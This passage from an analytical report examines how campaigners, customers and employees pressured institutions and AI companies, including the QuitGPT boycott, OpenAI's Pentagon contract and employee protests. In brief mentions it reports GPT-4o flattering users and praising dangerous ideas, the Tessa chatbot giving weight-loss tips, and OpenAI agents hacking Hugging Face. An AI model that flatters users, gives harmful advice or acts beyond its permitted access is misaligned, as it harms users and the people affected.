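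One researcher coded every dispute and wrote a timeline, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 disputes, mostly because the first researcher had missed evidence, and resolved the disagreements by finding more sources and talking them through.

In their published coding, the challengers gained something in 30 of the 43 disputes, ranging from compensation for one person to a new law. In 16, an institution dropped the disputed system or project. This success rate is much higher than the one King found for boycotts, but the collection probably contains too many successes, because many of the cases came from earlier studies that dealt partly with algorithms institutions had abandoned.

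Only about nine of the disputes involved a frontier developer, and some of those, such as a lawsuit over antisemitic suggestions in Google's search box, had little to do with frontier models. Most of the other disputes involved public bodies, such as benefits agencies and police forces, or other companies.

### How institutions resisted

Pi and colleagues sorted the institutions' responses into six kinds. Many institutions used more than one.

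| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer |
| Denying or playing down harm | A leader of NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | NEDA suspended the chatbot |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company | A court rejected the argument |
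| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam grading system "robust" | The government dropped it within days |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret | The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula, but had not finished by 2026 |
| Delaying or conceding only a little | Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for intrusive monitoring of workers, and kept monitoring them | The dispute continues |

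The people who challenged Idaho's cuts to their care got round the secrecy by arguing that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. Pi and colleagues recommend basing challenges on fair procedure, because an institution can more easily control a purely technical argument. Someone fighting an algorithm's decision may find it more useful to know their legal rights than to know how the algorithm works.

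Technical understanding helped more in Missouri. Before using a new algorithm to decide who qualified for Medicaid services, the state published it. Legal aid groups and an audit found errors, and the state delayed the change. A few informed people were enough to cause the delay, but only because the state had let them see the algorithm.

### Why some disputes ended quickly

Pi and colleagues identified five factors that shaped what happened:

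- how clear the harm was, and who had caused it
- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted publicity
- what giving way would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a decision
- how the challengers framed the problem

They argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. For example, European regulators fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no base in the EU. Writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books could enforce their claims in an American court, and they won a settlement.

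Disputes ended quickly when several of these factors favoured the challengers. In August 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide many university places. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades, disproportionately at state schools. Students protested and threatened legal action, and within days the government went back to teachers' grades.

NEDA replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa in May 2023. Activists and experts soon found that it was giving weight-loss tips, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA suspended Tessa in June.

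In both disputes the harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and the institution could stop using the system without losing much. The challengers also didn't need to know much about AI. A student could compare the algorithm's grade with the teacher's, and anyone could ask Tessa a question and read the answer.

Google had earlier let Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, expire in response to employee protests, but Project Nimbus was much harder to stop. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed this $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have signed letters or organised demonstrations against it, alleging that the technology supports a military occupation. The companies say it isn't for military work. The contract prevents them from denying service to particular government bodies or ending service because of a boycott.

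In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter prompted a worldwide debate about regulation, but developers did not pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

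Pi and colleagues give the same two reasons for the failure of the pause letter and the campaign against Nimbus. They argue that the harms were mostly anticipated, so people felt less urgency and disagreed about who would be responsible, and that the demands threatened the companies' core interests. The first reason fits the pause letter better than Nimbus, whose critics say the harm is already happening. The terms of the Nimbus contract may be enough to explain why Google and Amazon did not withdraw.

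### What this means for demands to slow AI development

The five factors are plausible, but Pi and colleagues have not tested them on new disputes. They drew the factors from the same 43 cases the factors are supposed to explain, and they already knew how most of those cases had ended. Knowing that the challengers won may make a harm seem clearer. The sample wasn't random, and because it came from public sources, it left out private complaints and changes that companies made internally.

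Pi and colleagues also did not measure how well the challengers understood the technology, so we can't tell whether better-informed challengers won more often. Future researchers could record whether each group had expert help, or accurately described the system in its first complaint, and compare how often these groups and others won.

Only two of the 43 disputes were about slowing the development of more powerful AI in general. One was the pause letter, and the other was a 30-day hunger strike in 2025 by Guido Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop developing human-level AI until safety rules were in place. There were no reports of Anthropic talking to him. Two failures are weak evidence that such demands always fail, but these demands are harder to win than the dispute over A-levels. The British government could replace its algorithm with teachers' grades, whereas a frontier developer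 has no easy substitute for its next model. No court or regulator could have ordered the six-month pause.

For disputes like these, Pi and colleagues suggest gathering evidence and securing procedural safeguards before demanding that a company withdraw a system. They mention coordinated requests under freedom of information laws. But these laws cover government records, so the requests might reveal what a developer told officials about a model but not much about the developer's training plans.

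Campaigners have had more success against the data centres that AI development needs. In 2024 residents of Peculiar, Missouri, learned of plans for a $1.5 billion data centre that local officials couldn't discuss freely because they had signed confidentiality agreements. A woman who had helped defeat a similar project in Chesterton, Indiana, shared her campaign materials with the residents. That October, Peculiar's elected board removed data centres from the town's permitted land uses, which effectively ended the project. The residents could win without persuading an AI company because their own officials could refuse the project. But a developer can try another town, so campaigners would need to win in many places to slow the training of new models.

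## Customers who left or complained: cases from AI companies

Most people deal with AI companies only as customers. They can leave or complain, but they can't refuse a project as the town of Peculiar did. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT, and OpenAI agreed to change a military contract three days after announcing it. The previous summer, ChatGPT users had complained until OpenAI brought back an old model.

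### From a donation to a military contract

QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, began in January 2026 as a protest over political donations. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. The organisers said their first Instagram post got 20 million views in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely.

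The campaign grew much faster after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, but Anthropic insisted on explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons that strike without human oversight.

The talks collapsed on Friday 27 February. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified military networks. Altman had voiced support for Anthropic's position earlier that week, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

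US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday, according to Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, a post for the app analytics company Sensor Tower. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775%, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store. That night Altman took questions on X and admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed".

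One-star reviews doubled again on Sunday. On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and published new contract language on surveillance. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, but the two sides had not yet signed the change. OpenAI gave way before the protest that QuitGPT had planned outside its headquarters for Tuesday.

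Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. The first jump came on the day Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, so some of the new users were probably rewarding Anthropic more than punishing OpenAI. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower report (Huang, 2026), found that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March.

ChatGPT's losses look smaller when measured by use. Its daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday, but people probably use it less at weekends, and Lee puts the fall from the previous week at 2%. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

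### How much the boycott could have cost

By early March, QuitGPT was claiming 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* says the total includes people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. It could therefore include people who had never paid for ChatGPT. The campaign said on its website that the number was an estimate based partly on "share counts on social media", according to TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation*.

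OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers at the time, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). So 2.5 million people were about 0.3% of weekly users. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) put its revenue at $2 billion a month. The table shows what OpenAI would have lost if different numbers of people had cancelled a $20 monthly plan.

| Number of cancellations | Monthly loss | Share of subscribers | Share of revenue |
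|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (every claimed action) | $50 million | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 million (the website's claim, according to MediaPost) | $30 million | 3% | 1.5% |
| 200,000 (the organisers' later estimate) | $4 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The first row is an upper bound, since pledges and shares cost OpenAI nothing directly. The second comes from MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* but is hard to reconcile with the organisers' later estimate that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. That estimate has not been independently confirmed either. Free users who left would have saved OpenAI some computing costs, though it was also starting to earn money by showing them advertisements.

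OpenAI's published figures are too rounded to show how many subscribers left. It reported "more than 50 million" subscribers on 27 February and "over 50 million" on 31 March. It had also said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers, so new sign-ups could have offset a substantial loss.

The boycott doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. On 27 February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. During the month of the boycott, investors committed another $12 billion at the same valuation, bringing the total to $122 billion by 31 March.

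A small loss can change a company's decision if the company gives up little by conceding. By the organisers' estimate, the boycott would have cost OpenAI about $48 million in revenue over a year. OpenAI gave up very little by adding two paragraphs to a contract, provided the Pentagon agreed.

### Why OpenAI changed the contract

The timing suggests that the backlash influenced OpenAI, but customers were only part of it. Employees also objected, and OpenAI can replace a $20 subscriber much more easily than a senior researcher. Many employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, and Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Altman made the "opportunistic and sloppy" remark in an internal post to employees and only later shared it on X.

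Specialists also found a gap in the contract. It limited monitoring of Americans' "private information", but government agencies can buy location and browsing data from brokers without a warrant. During the Saturday question session, critics asked whether the military could use OpenAI's models to analyse that data. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, replied, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." Two days later, the new language covered "commercially acquired" data.

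This is the best evidence in the episode that understanding made a difference. Somebody had to know that agencies buy personal data and notice that the contract might not cover those purchases. But a few lawyers and researchers could do that. Most people who deleted the app probably knew only that OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused one.

Anthropic's refusal also helped by giving critics a rival's terms to compare with OpenAI's and giving customers an alternative. Kahn cites a report in *The Atlantic* that the analysis of bought data had been a major obstacle in Anthropic's own talks, so critics may have learned about the problem from that dispute. The Pentagon also had reasons to be flexible, since it had just fallen out with one supplier and said it had never intended to spy on Americans.

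These pressures all peaked over one weekend, so nobody can measure their effects separately. The most plausible account is that angry customers and employees made the problem urgent, and better-informed critics influenced what OpenAI fixed.

### What the amendment left open

The amendment says that the military "shall not" intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and that this rules out tracking them with bought data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

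The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could let an official argue that information about Americans was collected by accident while watching someone else. The promise also doesn't protect foreigners, who make up most of ChatGPT's users. RANE's *OpenAI to amend deal with Pentagon amid backlash* (2026) notes that Altman mentioned no change to the terms on lethal autonomous weapons, the other main issue in Anthropic's dispute.

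OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards matter more than the contract's wording. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, while its own models run only in the cloud. OpenAI runs its own safety filters and keeps staff with security clearance involved. But outsiders can't inspect those safeguards or read the whole contract, which OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing. Charles Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, said the published section alone wasn't enough to judge how strong the limits were. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

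OpenAI kept the contract, and the amendment did not address the donations that started the boycott. The organisers say they will continue until OpenAI's executives stop giving to Trump and to technology companies' super PACs. The amendment also did not immediately calm customers. According to Huang, uninstalls peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9–15 March, a week after OpenAI published the new terms.

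### ChatGPT's market share months later

ChatGPT's share of app use had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the lost share went to Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

Figures from the web analytics company Similarweb suggest that ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic fell more slowly after the boycott. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* reports that the share fell from 75.7% to 61.7% in the year to February 2026, or about 1.2 percentage points a month. By October it was 56.6%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which is a fall of about 0.6 points a month.

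Claude's share of web visits grew from 3.3% to 11.7% over the same eight months. The boycott may have introduced many people to Claude, but other factors contributed to the growth. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and advertising, and notes that the app had been climbing since late January. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements with an 11% rise in daily users.

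Some of the gain has since faded. Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users fell from 16.6% in July to 14.4% in August, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). People who try Claude also don't necessarily leave ChatGPT. An earlier edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month.

ChatGPT meanwhile passed a billion monthly app users in May. It accounted for 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, and its sessions had been rising since July (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)). OpenAI probably lost some customers permanently because of the boycott, but too few to distinguish from losses to ordinary competition.

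### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI has also yielded to customers who wanted a less cautious product. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it praise almost anything users said, including dangerous ideas. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, such as users clicking a thumbs-up. Users had therefore helped cause the problem by rewarding answers they liked. Many of them also mocked the flattery, and their complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

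On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. It said that in targeted tests GPT-5 gave flattering answers less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around the old model, some found the new one cold, and others felt they had lost a friend. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days. A week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in flattery.

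The users who wanted GPT-4o back changed OpenAI's decision faster and more clearly than the boycott did. They asked for one thing, many were paying customers, and OpenAI could switch an existing model back on. But they were defending a model that critics considered too eager to please, and users in distress may be the most attached to a chatbot that always agrees. Teaching people about chatbot flattery might have persuaded some of these users to accept GPT-5, though others already knew about the criticism and still wanted GPT-4o.

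OpenAI's reversal lasted six months. During that time, families sued the company over deaths that they blamed partly on GPT-4o, and it began passing some emotional conversations to more cautious models. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Thousands of people signed petitions to keep the model, but this time OpenAI went ahead with retiring it.

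Of 900 million weekly users, 0.1% is at most about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of subscribers. That could be several times the number who cancelled because of QuitGPT, so size doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the first group and partly satisfied the second. What OpenAI had to do to give way explains it better. In August, it only had to restore GPT-4o, which it had just switched off, but by February keeping GPT-4o meant continuing to offer a model at the centre of several lawsuits.

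The retirement of GPT-4o also makes the boycott harder to measure. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* distinguishes people in the political campaign from those angry about GPT-4o, but both groups had reason to cancel in the same month.

### Why one large buyer can outweigh many subscribers

Businesses supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue by the end of March 2026, or at least $800 million a month. If they had moved about 6% of that spending to a rival, OpenAI would have lost as much as if all 2.5 million QuitGPT boycotters had cancelled a $20-a-month plan. Alberto argues in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that Anthropic's lead among business customers should worry OpenAI more than the boycott.

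Campaigners can reach some of these buyers through the people who work or study there. The QuitGPT organisers say one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over $1 million a year. Matching that loss would take about 4,200 individual subscribers cancelling. A university also has computer scientists and lawyers who can examine a contract, so a few well-informed people could influence a large purchase.

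Government contracts are larger still. OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over one year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). About 830,000 people on the $20-a-month plan would together pay $200 million in a year, and that is four times the number of cancellations the organisers claim to have caused.

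Large buyers may want fewer restrictions on AI. The Pentagon threatened to end a $200 million contract with Anthropic unless the company loosened its rules. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Pentagon's threat to label the company a supply-chain risk was more serious because the label could also push military contractors to stop using Claude, which a consumer boycott could not do.

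## Employees who objected: cases from AI companies

OpenAI employees were among those who objected to the company's Pentagon contract. Such employees already understand AI and can hurt a company in ways that customers can't.

### Why some researchers have leverage

Very few people know how to improve the most capable AI models, and rival companies compete to hire them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the largest pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

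If each departure costs a company $5 million in recruitment, higher pay and lost time, ten departures would cost $50 million. OpenAI would lose about as much in a year from the 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claim, but ten colleagues are much easier to organise than 200,000 strangers.

A threat to leave is most convincing when a rival already does what the employee wants. In February 2026, an OpenAI researcher who disliked the Pentagon's terms could apply to Anthropic, which had refused them. Someone who objects to building stronger models has no frontier developer to move to, because all of them are building such models. Departures can even speed up the race. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021, and the two companies now compete to release the best model.

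Researchers' leverage depends on the work they do. A company that loses the people who train its models may miss a release date, but one that loses safety researchers can probably still release on time. AI may also reduce all researchers' leverage. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days.

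Workers outside the frontier developers mainly put pressure on companies that sell or use AI, and few of them are as hard to replace as the frontier developers' employees. In 2018 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with the US immigration agency ICE, but Microsoft kept the contract.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's employees won an early victory in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would let its Maven contract lapse in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

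The contract was reportedly worth no more than $15 million at first, although internal emails suggested that the work could grow to $250 million a year. The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. It said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. In April 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified military work, and Google defended the work.

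Those 600 signers were about 0.3% of the workforce of Google's parent company, compared with about 5% who signed in 2018. Employees may have become more afraid to sign because Google had fired dozens of people in 2024 after sit-ins over its contract with the Israeli government. Some of the 2018 objectors had also left. Google also had more to lose by refusing military work, because several rivals now wanted it.

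In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

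More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed an open letter calling for limits on military AI by the Thursday evening, some anonymously (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). A later version of TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at nearly a thousand. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on the Friday anyway, but tightened the terms on surveillance a few days later.

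The letter's reasoning was sound, but the signers could only tell each other their positions and couldn't commit their employers to anything. Researchers at Anthropic may have had more influence on the company's dealings with the Pentagon, since Curi reports that they complicated its later efforts to reach an agreement.

### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much power they could have, but they used it to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* notes that the signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had at first sided with the board.

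About 95% of employees signed, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered a job to anyone who left, so employees could carry out their threat without losing their income. Fortune (2023) concluded that the prospect of a brain drain ended the attempt to remove Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

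The employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many admired Altman too, so we can't tell how much the money mattered.

OpenAI's employees forced out directors who had been able to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and who were supposed to put the company's mission before its profits. This is the clearest case of staff overruling the people in charge of a frontier developer, and public understanding of AI had almost nothing to do with it. It also shows that powerful employees do not necessarily make a company more cautious.

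### The argument over a super PAC

In 2026, OpenAI employees objected to political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the PAC said they would give another $25 million in 2026. The couple also gave a separate $25 million to MAGA Inc., a donation that set off the QuitGPT boycott.

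OpenAI itself did not donate. According to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, Lehane had told staff in February that the company would not fund such groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. That same week, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group campaigning for more regulation. But some OpenAI employees saw Brockman's money as their leadership's attempt to block regulation, and at a meeting in May they questioned Lehane about Leading the Future.

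*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a blog post on the subject before the company published it. The published version, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Employees were not satisfied, and Lovely, drawing on internal messages, describes ten days of argument on the company's Slack.

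On 11 June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of the decision more than three months later, from a New York Times report of 30 September that Stan (2026) relays in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

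Brockman addressed the employees directly and called their distraction a problem, which is good evidence that they influenced him. But the donation was already late when the argument on Slack started in June. Leading the Future had said in February that it would arrive by the end of March. One of Lovely's sources says Brockman also had his own doubts, so the staff may have prompted a decision he was already considering.

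The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. It had an interest in saying so, and OpenAI employees later said they would pool more than $200,000 for it. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that some of the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff had also given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom Brockman opposed, and to groups backing him.

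If the employees did stop the second donation, they deprived Leading the Future of about 125 times as much money as they pledged to the Guardrails Alliance. But they did not cripple the super PAC, which had also received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman's wording left open a later donation by him.

### OpenAI's support for state laws

OpenAI also became more supportive of state AI laws in 2026. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois, and on 9 September it endorsed four bills in California. The California bills cover independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people who use companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make DNA to order.

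OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. The company gives a different explanation. Lehane writes that it reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in what its models could do. A spokesperson told Curi that there is "a lot of debate" inside OpenAI, but that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy.

These explanations are compatible, because researchers see the technology first and explain it to executives. Curi's sources also say executives adapted because of public backlash and safety incidents. Once they regarded some regulation as inevitable, helping to write it made sense.

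OpenAI also risked fairly little by endorsing the California bills. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision. The bill on DNA screening imposes duties only on other companies. An endorsement in the spring, when legislators could still have weakened or dropped the bills, would have been stronger evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind.

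Some people in Washington think OpenAI's researchers have too much influence. A source close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Because the first source was complaining, the remark is better evidence of the researchers' influence than what the researchers say about it themselves.

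### A petition addressed to Washington

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports that senior executives also signed it. By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

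The signers wanted Washington to back an international framework. They did not ask their employers to slow down alone, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that doing so would be too damaging for any single company.

This statement is hard to call a protest. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A company gives up nothing by agreeing that it should slow down if a government makes everyone else slow down too. The statement could still matter to legislators, who now have evidence that many of the people building AI want a way to slow it.

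The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, perhaps 4–5% of the company if it employed a little under 10,000 people. That is far below the 95% who signed in support of Altman in 2023, although this time nobody told the other employees that their jobs or shares depended on signing.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said they were more focused on beating their rivals than on safety (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

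Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, as sceptics often do when AI companies talk about danger, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, backed parts of the warning (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

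Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Someone who read only the posts could easily mistake his prediction for a report of misconduct.

Others had given similar warnings before Coxon, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon's warning reached a much larger audience, but Forlini (2026) wrote that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. He did not name a specific decision for readers to demand from Anthropic, and Anthropic did not announce a concession to him.

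Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. He had already threatened to act in August, so the resignation gave him an insider's support for something he already wanted to do. Coxon may have gained more influence over politicians by leaving than he had over Anthropic as a new employee, but he can no longer object from inside the company.

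### Three firings at OpenAI

Objecting from inside a company has its own risks. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was also the main technical contact for the outside review of the incident by METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI.

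OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company said it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation". OpenAI did not publish the details.

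The three told a different story:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she reported it within minutes.

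In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the company had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. They wanted OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outsiders, and they worried that their colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also denied leaking to a news site that had reported on the company's new model, Astra.

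OpenAI replied that the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator and had happened more than once. It gave NPR an internal memo for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In the memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and breaking them can be a fair reason to fire someone. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics could give the same reason. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, other employees may say less to organisations such as METR until they know what they are allowed to share.

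On 12 September Altman had publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit that access, but the company said it still stood by the commitment. This promise will be easier to check, because METR and similar groups will know whether they get the access and can tell the public if they are free to do so.

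### Which demands companies accepted

| Case | What employees wanted | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google to drop a Pentagon contract | Google let it lapse and made a pledge on weapons | The pledge ended in February 2025 |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The board to reinstate him and resign | He returned and most of the board left | Altman still runs OpenAI |
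| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI signed a deal, then tightened it | OpenAI kept the contract |
| Google letter, April 2026 | No classified military work | Google defended the work | No concession |
| Leading the Future, June 2026 | OpenAI's leaders to stop funding it | Brockman planned no second donation | At least until the end of September |
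| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request | Depends on governments |

Employees did best when a single company or person could give way without losing much. Google could do without Maven's early revenue, and Brockman kept $25 million that a super PAC had expected from him. Altman's return is the exception, because most of the directors lost their seats. In that case, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave at once, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

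None of these campaigns made a company delay a model or stop training one, though reporters seldom hear about it when an employee privately persuades a manager to run another test.

### Employees or the Hugging Face incident?

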